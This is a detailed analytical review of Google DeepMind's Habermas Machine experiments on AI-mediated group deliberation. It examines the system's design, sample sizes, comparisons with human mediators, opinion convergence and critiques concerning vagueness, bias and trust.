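# The Habermas Machine experiments: AI and human mediators, group agreement and minority views

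## How the Habermas Machine works and how it was tested

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that reads the written opinions of a small group of people who disagree about a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and drafts a short text that the whole group might endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024) that UK participants preferred these texts to ones by human mediators 56% of the time, and that groups were less divided after the process than before it. The result drew attention because it suggested a cheaper way to do part of the work of citizens' assemblies, which are expensive and bring together randomly selected members of the public to deliberate over policy. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Christopher Summerfield, a co-author, hoped the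 system would give political leaders a better sense of public opinion than surveys do. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the system has become the default example of AI improving group discussion.

### Mediation in private

DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine to do caucus mediation, in which a mediator keeps the parties to a dispute apart, hears each one privately, and then puts a single proposal to everyone, worded so that all of them can accept it. In the standard procedure, participants never speak to one another or read one another's opinions. They learn about the rest of the group only from the group statement, which the machine drafts on the group's behalf.

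Tessler and colleagues see practical advantages in having people write in private. In open discussion, some people talk more than others, some take extreme positions to pull the group their way, and some adjust what they say to suit the company. Writing in private avoids much of this, though they concede that it also removes tone of voice and the chance to get to know the person on the other side.

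The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher and a leading theorist of deliberative democracy. The DeepMind team credit him with the idea that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. The experiments fit that idea only loosely, because Habermas had in mind people who can challenge any claim and who answer one another with reasons, and the participants never reply to one another. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) criticises the design for confining participation to an individual, private space and leaving people only to supply opinions and grade the results.

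### One round, step by step

A session lasted about an hour and covered three questions, at roughly 15 minutes each, in groups of up to five. Before it began, participants rated how far they agreed with a position statement on each question ("Taxes are too high", for instance). Each question then went through the same steps:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, usually a position with a reason attached.
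2. The machine turns the opinions into several candidate group statements, normally four. Participants give each one two ratings, for how strongly they endorse it and for how well it argues its case, and then rank the candidates.
3. A ranked-choice count of those rankings produces a winner. Each participant writes a private critique of it.
4. The machine takes the critiques, together with the original opinions and the first winner, and produces revised statements. Participants rate and rank these too.
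5. Participants choose between the winner of the first vote and the winner of the second.

The two ratings are separate because a person can find a statement well argued and still disagree with it. Each round ended with a short survey about whether and how participants' views had changed. After the third question, participants rated the position statements again. They knew that an algorithm had written the group statements.

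One session in the study's supplementary materials, described in the LessWrong explainer, was about compulsory voting. The winning first statement said that compulsion might have benefits but argued mostly against it. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. The critiques led to only minor changes. By the end, four of the five participants thought the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth, who had stopped taking part by the critique phase, still disagreed. The machine can therefore go beyond summarising participants' views and add a new proposal that the group may adopt.

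### Inside the machine

The Habermas Machine uses two language models. The larger one writes candidate group statements. It is a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. DeepMind fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on sets of opinions and critiques paired with group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. It did this in three iterations, each with new participants. DeepMind used machine-written statements as training examples only if their quality was rated above 5 on a 7-point scale, according to *Habermas Machine*.

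The smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the personalized reward model. It takes the question, one participant's opinion (plus their critique, in the second half of a round) and one candidate statement, and outputs a single number estimating how much that participant would agree with the statement. The personalization is based only on the paragraph or two the participant has written, as the model has no profile of them.

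To train it, the researchers split participants' real rankings into pairs of statements and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. If two statements score *a* and *b* for a participant, the predicted chance that the participant prefers the first is exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

The Habermas Machine selects each group statement through a simulated election. The larger model drafts 16 candidates, the reward model predicts how each group member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from those predicted rankings. The system repeats this procedure for each statement participants see, so four statements require 64 drafts and four simulated elections. Participants then vote on the statements, and the researchers count those votes by the same rule.

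The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats each of the others head to head wins outright. Sometimes no candidate does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories. A chain, such as the one from A to C through B, is only as strong as the victory in it with the fewest voters behind it. The winner is the candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

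The choice of voting rule matters because 16 drafts by one model from the same five opinions are likely to include near-duplicates, which split the vote if each member names a single favourite. Suppose three of five members favour a compromise, which appears in three almost identical wordings, and two favour a harder line. In a simple vote, each wording of the compromise may get one vote, and the harder line wins with two. Under the Schulze method, the harder line loses 3–2 to each wording, so one of the wordings wins, and adding a fourth would not change that. Social choice theorists call this property independence of clones.

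A 2022 forerunner by Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind combined predicted scores instead of rankings, using formulas that ranged from weighing all participants equally to counting only the most dissenting one. A ranking gives everyone one ballot of equal weight, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) object in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that it may reward those who exaggerate.

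The election seems to matter more than the fine-tuning of the model that writes the drafts. The researchers tested versions of the machine without the fine-tuning, without the election, and without both. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly.

The *Science* article also compares the small, fine-tuned reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune. The reward model did better. As the LessWrong explainer points out, the comparison tested only how well the two models could predict participants' rankings. Gemini did not write group statements for live groups, so the test gives little idea of how a current model would do as a mediator.

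### Seven experiments and their samples

The researchers collected the training and evaluation data between January and August 2023. The first five rows of the table cover the seven evaluation experiments, because the main cohorts count as three experiments. The last two rows list people who contributed in other ways.

| Group | Purpose | Participants | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cohorts (three experiments) | Run the full procedure, test which parts of the machine matter, and try it on topics absent from its training | 1,692 in 349 groups | Crowdsourcing |
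| Critique exclusion | Check whether revised statements win because of the critiques or merely because they come later | 245 in 50 groups | Crowdsourcing |
| Opinion exposure cohort | See what happens when people read and rate each other's opinions with no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | Crowdsourcing |
| Human mediator | Compare the machine's statements with human ones | 439 in 75 groups | Crowdsourcing |
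| Virtual citizens' assembly | Repeat the procedure with a representative sample | 200 | Stratified random selection |
| Third-party raters | Judge machine and human statements from outside the groups | 155 | Crowdsourcing |
| Training groups | Supply the opinions, critiques, ratings and rankings used in training | 2,473 in 578 groups | Crowdsourcing |

These figures add up to 5,576. Tessler and colleagues give the total as 5,734, and the main article doesn't show where the other 158 people belong. Their figure of 2,673 people for the evaluation data equals the sum of the table's first four rows minus the 75 human mediators.

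Only 439 of the 5,734 participants took part in the comparison with human mediators, and 75 of them were the mediators, which left 364 to judge the statements. The total is easy to misread because the abstract gives it in the same sentence that reports participants' preference for the machine's statements over those of human mediators. Palomo Hernández, for one, repeats it without a breakdown. The mediators were participants rather than professionals. The researchers picked one per group at random, gave that person instructions, and promised a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. This experiment had no critique phase with the human mediator, so it compared first drafts.

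Only the assembly in the study had a representative sample. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited the assembly's 200 members to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and followed the same procedure as the main cohorts, with the machine as the only mediator. The finding that people preferred the machine to human mediators therefore comes entirely from participants recruited through a crowdsourcing platform.

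### Limits that apply to every experiment

All the participants were adults living in the UK, and they discussed British issues. Tessler and colleagues say they have no reason to think the results depend on anything specific to the UK. They may well be right, but they did not test this.

Crowdsourcing is a more serious concern, but there is better evidence to address it. The assembly, with its representative sample, gave results similar to those of the main cohorts. A reanalysis of the crowdsourced data using propensity weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of people the sample under-represents, also gave similar results. Such weighting can correct only for measured traits, such as age or income. People who will spend an hour writing paragraphs about politics for a fee may be more patient with other people's views than the average citizen, and demographic weighting would not correct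 for that difference.

The researchers wrote 175 example questions and had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more from them. They reviewed the output for safety, ethics, clarity and the potential to stimulate diverse discussion, which left about 5,500. Palomo Hernández's objection that this puts an AI system in charge of the political agenda seems too strong, because people wrote the examples and rejected nearly half of the generated questions. The vetting is a bigger problem for the evidence. Its stated aim was to minimise the risk of offensive commentary, and the questions most likely to provoke such commentary are presumably also the hardest to mediate. The final set still included Brexit, immigration and the privatisation of the National Health Service, but it under-represents the kind of argument in which people insult each other.

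The machine also cannot check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. If participants' opinions are ill-informed or harmful, the group statement may be too. The paper acknowledges this and notes that other democratic processes also depend on what people bring to them. Ordinary citizens' assemblies, though, have a phase for fact-finding and expert testimony, which the virtual one left out. The paper says any real use should be part of a larger deliberative process with carefully chosen participants.

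The researchers have stronger replies about how they conducted the research. They state that they preregistered the sample sizes, exclusion rules and primary analyses for all the evaluation experiments, meaning that they filed these publicly in advance and could not quietly change them to suit the data. The article's reference list has five such registrations, whose titles appear to match the three main cohorts, the human mediator experiment and the critique exclusion experiment. The opinion exposure cohort and the assembly have no separate entry, though one of the five may cover them. The researchers describe some findings as exploratory, including the shifts of opinion on particular questions in the assembly. They have also published the questions and the human feedback data from training and evaluation, so outsiders can rerun the analyses or train their own reward model.

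## Comparing AI-written and human-written statements

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. In each round, the other members ranked and rated one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine. The groups did this for four questions, so the 364 people judging made at most about 1,450 comparisons.

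Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. A regression model that accounts for each participant judging several pairs estimates the probability of choosing the machine's statement at 0.575, with a 95% interval from 0.535 to 0.614. The preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Even at the top of that interval, participants would choose the human mediator's statement in almost four out of ten comparisons.

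The 56% is a share of comparisons, but people easily mistake it for a share of participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), for instance, gives it as the proportion of participants who preferred AI statements. The figure could arise if everyone slightly favoured the AI statements, or if 12% of participants chose them every time and the other 88% chose at random (12 + 44 = 56).

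Participants also rated the machine's statements higher, with odds ratios of 1.36 for endorsement and 1.54 for quality. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratio compares the odds of a high rating for the two kinds of statement, wherever "high" begins on the seven-point scale. If half the participants agreed with a human statement (odds of 1 to 1), a ratio of 1.36 would mean that about 58% agreed with the machine's. If half rated the human statement as good, a ratio of 1.54 would mean that about 61% rated the machine's as good. Given the margins of error, the difference between the two ratios is too small to show that the machine had a larger advantage in quality than in endorsement.

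### What outside raters thought

The 155 third-party raters judged the statements on nine dimensions. The table gives the results that Tessler and colleagues describe in the article.

| Dimension | Result | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Machine higher | 0.001 |
| Illogical | Machine lower | 0.022 |
| Reflects the writer's own opinion | Machine lower | 0.028 |
| Captures the majority view | Machine higher | 0.037 |
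| Fair summary of the opinions | No significant difference | – |
| Includes the minority view | No significant difference | – |
| Polarizing | No significant difference | – |

Only the first result is strong. Testing nine dimensions creates a fair chance of finding a difference or two by luck, and the usual strict correction would require a P value below about 0.006. The other three differences all favour the machine but don't meet that standard.

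In the abstract, Tessler and colleagues write that participants rated the AI statements as more "informative, clear, and unbiased". The measure behind "unbiased" appears to be whether a statement reflected its writer's own opinion. Keeping one's own opinion out is a virtue in a mediator, but most readers will take "unbiased" to mean fair to both sides, and the raters found no difference in fairness. The article's one-page summary even lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which external judges rated the machine higher, which the question about a fair summary doesn't support. These ratings came from the 155 outsiders, not from the people whose opinions the statements described.

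### Longer statements

The machine's statements averaged about 126 words, about 20% more than the human mediators' average of 105. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated a difference in length and adjusted their methods over several pilot tests to get the human mediators to write more, but the gap remained.

Statement length affected rankings, endorsement and quality. Endorsement is the only measure for which the researchers report in the article that the machine kept its lead after they controlled for length, so that result is the safest of the three. The 56% comes from the rankings, and some of it may reflect a preference for longer text. Length may also help explain why outsiders found the machine's statements more informative.

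However, controlling for length can overcorrect. A mediator needs more words to include a fifth person's reservation, so removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for including it.

### How good were the human mediators?

The human mediators had some training, and bonuses of up to roughly half their base pay gave them good reason to try. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but this doesn't mean they were experienced.

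Unlike the human mediators, the Habermas Machine was trained for this exact task. Its training used participants' rankings and ratings in the same format, and the experiment scored it on the same kinds of judgment. It also generated 16 candidate statements and discarded 15. A closer human match would be someone who had written hundreds of these statements and seen which ones participants preferred.

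Professional mediators might not have done much better, because much of their skill lies in asking questions and building trust, and this format allowed neither. The experiment compares two ways of combining five paragraphs into one, which is a small part of what mediators do.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to testing the rest of a mediator's job. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 47.3% of disputes ended in impasse with an AI mediator, 58.0% with a human one and 54.3% with none. The AI and human conditions had only 55 and 50 disputes, so chance could easily explain the gap between them. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compares how well AI and human mediators prepare people to negotiate. Participants' short-term self-reports were broadly comparable for the two. But 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, against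 18.9% of the human mediators', and the issues at stake became slightly more important to people who had talked to the AI and less important to those who had talked to a human. A mediator can therefore get good ratings from users and still leave them less ready to compromise, and the Habermas Machine's comparison with humans relies heavily on ratings of this kind.

The DeepMind team put more weight on the machine's speed and its potential to serve much larger groups than on superior skill. The machine writes a statement in seconds, whereas the mediators took several minutes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that human mediators are competitive with the AI in groups of up to five, the only sizes the experiments covered.

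Tessler and colleagues do not say in the article whether they labelled the two statements in this experiment, so it is unclear whether participants knew which one the machine wrote. In the standard procedure, they knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. Labels could have made 56% an underestimate, because some people distrust an algorithm's output even when it is better, or an overestimate, because others may expect a machine to be more neutral than a fellow participant. Without labels, participants could still have guessed from the style.

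### What made the statements better

The critique phase improved the statements. In the three main cohorts, participants chose the revised winner over the initial winner 68%, 64% and 66% of the time, and the preference remained after controlling for length.

Participants might have preferred the revised statements because they had spent several more minutes on the question by then, and people tend to value what they have worked for (effort justification). The critique exclusion experiment tested this with 245 new participants. They all wrote critiques, then judged new statements, some from a machine that had received the critiques and some from a machine that hadn't. Participants still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, again after controlling for length. Since their effort was the same for both, the content of the critiques mattered. Participants may partly have been rewarding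 statements that addressed their own complaints, but the critique phase is meant to address those complaints.

The human mediators didn't get to revise their statements in response to comments, so nobody knows whether the machine would have kept its lead if both had revised. The revised statements beat the initial ones by more than the machine beat the humans. These two figures come from different experiments, and effort justification (valuing something more because you worked on it) may inflate the first. But they suggest that letting people comment on a draft may matter at least as much as who writes it.

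In the Habermas Machine, the simulated election contributed more than the fine-tuning of the model that writes the drafts, but later work makes that finding harder to generalise. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests a version of the procedure rebuilt on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with between 1 and 50 candidate statements per election. An election with one candidate has no effect, so if elections help, scores should improve as candidates are added. The score, which is based on how improbable a text is according to a language model, was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50, with no clear trend in between. This automatic score may not capture what people like.

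*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a statement on a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Two AI judges took each agent's point of view and decided whether a statement represented that agent better than one that a model had written in a single attempt. The method closest to the Habermas Machine, in which one model drafts 15 candidates and the agents rank them, won 24% of these comparisons under one judge and 36% under the other. When the agents also wrote the candidates, and the Schulze method picked the winner from their rankings, the figures were 62% and 93%. Replacing the Schulze method with another way of counting the same rankings changed little.

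These results don't refute DeepMind's, which came from human participants. Low and colleagues used only ten deliberations, asked for deliberately varied candidate statements, and let the agents' own statements accumulate over weeks. DeepMind's model, by contrast, aimed each draft at agreement. The quality of an election's result plausibly depends on how good the candidate statements are and how accurately the ballots are predicted. DeepMind had trained models on human feedback for both tasks, while the writers in the later tests were general-purpose models.

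### Newer models

The small reward model predicted participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, though this comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Tessler and colleagues reasonably concluded that fine-tuning a larger model would improve the machine further, but they did not try it.

The finding about prediction held at least into 2025. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 4,500 people in the US judge AI summaries of public opinions, and trained a small model on most of those judgments. On the remaining judgments, the small model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested.

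The choice of model seemed to matter less for writing summaries. The researchers used their small model to score summaries by 18 other models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Mini scored highest at 0.622, and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored lowest at 0.550. That is a narrow range for models of such different ability, but the small model's scores agree only moderately well with people's judgments, so they may be missing real differences.

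None of these newer tests asked people to choose between a model-written and a human-written statement of their own opinions. The 56% figure therefore applies only to a fine-tuned model from 2022 compared with amateurs, and a current model might do considerably better.

### Is the agreement bought with vagueness?

A statement can win support by being too vague to commit anyone to a position. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in larger groups might produce short, bland texts. For groups of five, the third-party ratings give some reassurance, because raters found the AI-written statements more informative than the human-written ones, which would be unlikely if the AI-written statements were vague.

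*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea more directly. It defines a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what the text implies in particular cases. For the question about reducing the prison population, one case is a proposal to replace most sentences under 12 months with community orders. Raters decide whether each statement supports the case or rules it out. If *p* is the average share of raters who think the statement supports it, the case scores 4*p*(1 − *p*). The score is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when nine in ten do, and 1 when raters split evenly. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases.

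Dong and colleagues measured the ambiguity of 612 winning statements from the virtual citizens' assembly, using 60 cases and 30 raters per question, and looked at the groups that had started with people on both sides. As ambiguity rose, the share of participants who strongly agreed with the statement fell significantly. The shares who slightly agreed or were neutral grew by about as much, and the share who disagreed hardly changed. Vaguer statements weakened support without reducing opposition, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They also found no reliable link between ambiguity and cross-group support in four public discussions on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements.

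This is weak evidence against the suspicion that the machine succeeds by being vague. The raters were language models playing characters, and one of the characters judging British prison policy was a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.48 with scores from real people on a separate set of 20 American campus speech policies, but Dong and colleagues ran no such check on the Habermas Machine's statements. They also did not control for length.

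The study is also correlational. Groups with deeper disagreements may get vaguer statements because they would reject anything sharper, and they would be less enthusiastic whatever the text said. Vagueness might then be winning over some opponents without the comparison showing it. The data also contain no human-written statements, so they can't show whether the machine is vaguer than a person would be. The reanalysis is not an outside check, because Michiel Bakker, a lead author of the *Science* article, is also an author of the reanalysis and of *Habermolt*.

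A statement can be unambiguous and still too general to act on. Low and colleagues measured specificity separately, on a five-point scale where 2 means a direction without specifics. The agents' elected statements averaged 2.2 under one AI judge and 1.5 under the other, while a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The effect of this specificity on support depended on the judge. Under GPT-5.4 Mini, the specific statement represented agents better than the single-attempt baseline in only 26% of comparisons. Under Claude Haiku 4.5, it did so in 87%, close to the elected statement's 93%. Because the AI judges differ so much, only a test with human participants can show how much agreement a group gives up when its statement becomes more specific.

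## Opinions before and after mediation

Because people can endorse a group statement without changing their minds about the question, Tessler and colleagues compared participants' ratings of each position statement at the start and end of a session. On average, groups that used the Habermas Machine ended slightly less divided than they began.

### The group agreement index

The group agreement index is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of a group that agree and disagree with a position statement. A group of five that splits 3–2 has 60% on one side and 40% on the other, so it scores 20. A 4–1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. In a group of five, one person changing sides can therefore change the score by 40 points, and one person moving from neutral to the larger side adds 20.

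The index does not measure which side is larger, so a group that goes from 4–1 in favour to 4–1 against still scores 60. It also does not measure how strongly people feel. A drop from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" has no effect, while a move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree", only two steps on the seven-point scale, counts as a full change of side.

In the three main cohorts, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, and all three gains were statistically significant. An average gain of about 8 points is equivalent to roughly one net change of side in every five group discussions, or one person in 25. Careless answering is unlikely to explain the gains, because a random change of side always lowers the index in a unanimous group and usually lowers it in a 4–1 group. It would tend to raise the index only in closely split groups.

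The share of unanimous groups in the first cohort rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, with similar shifts in the other two. This is largely the same effect as the 8.6-point rise in the average, though it sounds much bigger. If each newly unanimous group had started with a single holdout, those groups alone would have raised the average by about 6 points (15.8% of 40). A group also counted as unanimous if everyone was on the same side, however weakly.

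In surveys at the end of each round, participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases, had not changed in 60.3%, and had moved in some other way in 4.6%. Far more people reported moving towards the group than changed sides on net, presumably because most of them were already on the larger side or moved without crossing over.

In 66.6% of answers, participants also said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. Since only a third preferred their own paragraph, at least 27% of the answers must have come from people who reported no change of view and still preferred the group's wording. The machine seems to have put these people's views into better words without changing them.

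The more strongly a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the rest of the group's initial positions. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But the causation could also run the other way, because someone who has been persuaded by the others' arguments will naturally endorse a statement that contains them.

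Some people may also have changed their opinions just to be agreeable. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, which is evidence against this explanation. But people who like to fit in may not experience the desire to agree as pressure.

### Reading opinions without a mediator

Group statements show participants what the others think, and that alone might bring them closer together. In the opinion exposure cohort, which tested this possibility, 372 participants in 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement index fell by 0.5 points, which is not significantly different from zero (P = 0.64). In a direct comparison, this change differed significantly from the change in the mediated groups (P = 0.0058).

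The comparison groups wrote about a question, read what others thought and answered the same item twice, yet stayed as divided as before. Those steps alone are therefore unlikely to make people converge.

However, besides having no mediator, the comparison groups had no group statement to react to, wrote no critiques, and never saw a revised text. Any of these differences could explain the result. A plain list of the group's points of agreement might have worked as well as the machine's prose, or the extra thinking that a critique requires might have produced the convergence. Tessler and colleagues also recruited this cohort separately, and they don't describe randomly assigning people to one procedure or the other.

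Tessler and colleagues write in their one-page summary that division did not fall when participants "directly exchanged views, unmediated". But nobody in the opinion exposure cohort could reply to anyone, so the result is poor evidence that unmediated conversation fails. Real conversation may do better. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 people in the US discuss a policy by live text chat in groups of three, with no mediator. In the control groups, which had only watched an unrelated video beforehand, the distance between the two most extreme opinions shrank during the chat by an average of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (P = 0.008). Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, and the experiment had no groups without a chat for comparison.

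*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested what an AI adds when people can talk to each other. In its main study, 225 groups of three discussed how to divide a real donation budget among charities. Each group had one discussion with an AI that summarised, one with an AI that looked for problems such as premature consensus, and one with no AI. Agreement did not increase significantly more with either AI than without one.

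Consensus had little room to rise. After the first round of discussion, the median group already scored 91 out of 100, and participants knew that groups that agreed more would have more say over where the money went. A charity budget is also an easier subject than immigration, and these facilitators joined a chat instead of drafting statements for a vote. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine results, but it suggests that the machine's advantage could shrink against groups whose members can talk to one another.

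### Is it the AI or the mediation?

In the experiment with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that caucus mediation may bring people's views closer together, whoever does the mediating. If so, the critique phase may not be essential for convergence, because this experiment didn't have one.

The evidence for this is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and participants in those rounds had read both the machine's statement and the human's, so either could have changed their opinions. The rounds were also not randomly selected, and groups that preferred an amateur's first draft may have been unusually ready to agree. A proper test would show some groups only human statements and others only the machine's.

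Experiments in which people talk to an AI alone give some support to the idea. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares such conversations with two earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials and discusses an issue in small groups. The polls had reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13, whereas conversations with a language model about the same questions increased it by 0.11 for one poll and 0.10 for the other. About 44% of participants said that the AI had changed their views, but their views did not converge. Convergence probably depends on people learning what the rest of a group thinks and having something to agree on.

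### The virtual citizens' assembly

The 200 members of the virtual citizens' assembly discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. In the main cohorts, one group could converge on "yes" and another on "no". Because every assembly group discussed the same questions, the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

The agreement index rose much as it had in the main cohorts. Tessler and colleagues also found some evidence that opinion across the whole assembly shifted on five of the nine questions. The table shows the share of members on the stated side before and after mediation.

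| Position | Before | After | P value for the change in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | below 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | below 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | below 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | below 0.05 |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | below 0.05 |
| Oppose universal free childcare from birth | 33% | 41% | 0.156 |

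Opinion on Brexit did not change. In a February 2025 talk described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler called the shifts small but significant and said deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

There were nine of these exploratory tests, so I apply the same strict threshold (about 0.006) as for the nine third-party ratings. Only the shifts on prisons and asylum clearly meet it.

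On national pride, the share in favour rose by 15 percentage points, as much as for prisons, but this makes the result look stronger than it is. The statistical test uses the full seven-point ratings, and the evidence for a change in those was weaker. When many people start near neutral, small changes in their ratings can produce a large rise in the share in favour.

The assembly had no unmediated control group, so its results can't show that the machine caused any of these shifts. Members might have moved just as far after thinking about prisons for a quarter of an hour. They also heard no expert testimony, which might have moved them further in another direction.

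### Did the machine push people one way?

The shifts on prisons, asylum, the minimum wage and net zero were towards positions more common on the British left, but the shifts on national pride and childcare were not. One possible explanation is that the language model has a political slant that influenced participants.

To check whether slanted statements were moving people's opinions, Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect a text's meaning. They then calculated how often a group's statements fell on the "agree" side of its median opinion. If slanted statements were moving people, groups with more statements on that side should have shifted further towards agreement. The relationship was in that direction but not statistically significant (P = 0.152).

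Tessler and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude in their summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with both no effect and an effect twice as large as the estimate. Embeddings also measure a text's stance imperfectly, and such noise tends to hide real relationships.

The check also relies on differences between groups, so there would be little variation to detect if the model leaned the same way in every group. A statement close to the group's median can also influence people through its choice of arguments, or through a new proposal like the one in the session on compulsory voting.

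Parisi and colleagues show that an AI can change what groups decide without changing how much they agree. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues concluded that the facilitators often restated unusual proposals, which made those proposals seem more legitimate. This analysis was also exploratory, but it describes how a mediator could steer a group just by summarising.

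### Trust in a machine that seems objective

In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants may have judged the mediation favourably because an AI seemed objective to them. According to MINT Lab's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they think this trust may come from a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their point that different voting procedures can produce very different collective choices from the same inputs. Someone who sees the group statement as the neutral result of a calculation may defer to it, even though another voting rule or setting might have selected a different text.

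Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, raises a similar worry in *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the *Communications of the ACM* blog. He suggests that people who see AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically. He also suggests that people may judge identical statements differently depending on whether a machine or a person wrote them, and may be less likely to endorse an offer from a machine. He says participants saw the machine's statements as less biased, but that finding came from the outside raters. It is unclear how objective the participants thought the machine was.

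An experiment could test the effect of an AI label by showing groups identical statements, telling some that an AI wrote them and others that a person did, and comparing how far the groups converge. Tessler and colleagues report no such test. Experiments on related questions have found that labels make little difference. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), labelling a bot as AI had no significant effect on how many different arguments participants raised. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages remain as persuasive with an AI label. But Cohen and Kugelberg are concerned that the label makes a text *more* persuasive when the text claims to speak for the reader's own group.

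AI may deter people more outside the experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join deliberation run by AI than by humans and expected it to be of lower quality.

The DeepMind team do not seem to have published a direct reply to the letter. In their later article, Tessler, Evans and colleagues discuss the opposite problem, that people may distrust an algorithm even when it does better than a person. One remedy they propose would help with both problems. Participants would see the machine's predictions of how they will rank the candidate statements and could correct them. This would make it harder to mistake the predictions for facts, but it would not show participants how much depends on the choice of voting rule.

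### Respect, trust and empathy

Sætra mainly objects that the researchers measured agreement but not how participants felt about one another. Two people can accept the same paragraph on immigration and still think the other is a fool or a bigot. Sætra argues that much of the democratic value of talking to opponents comes from the friction, because it shows people the values behind a disagreement, and that the Habermas Machine removes this friction by design.

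The DeepMind team concede much of this. At the February 2025 talk, Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative". Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that it largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity. They say it is an open question whether a good proposal needs these, or whether people will stand by the proposal later without them. They also point out that a face-to-face meeting benefits only the people in the room, while a policy may affect millions who had no chance to attend. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process, and they usually felt they had influenced the outcome.

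Those answers are encouraging, but self-reports can be misleading about how a group is working. In the charity experiment, many participants who preferred an AI facilitator said it made the discussion more inclusive, yet the transcripts showed no consistent change in how evenly people contributed. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", although people can reasonably feel more included because someone acknowledged their point, even if they spoke no more than before.

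Li and colleagues asked participants about their empathy for people on the other side, before and after a group discussion. Before the discussion, people who had reflected on the policy with a chatbot reported slightly more empathy (0.15 standard deviations) than people who had reflected alone. Afterwards, people scored similarly on most of the survey's measures, however they had prepared. Li and colleagues suspect that the discussion gave everyone much of the benefit that some had already got from the chatbot. If they are right, a procedure in which participants never meet may miss an effect that a few minutes of ordinary conversation can produce.

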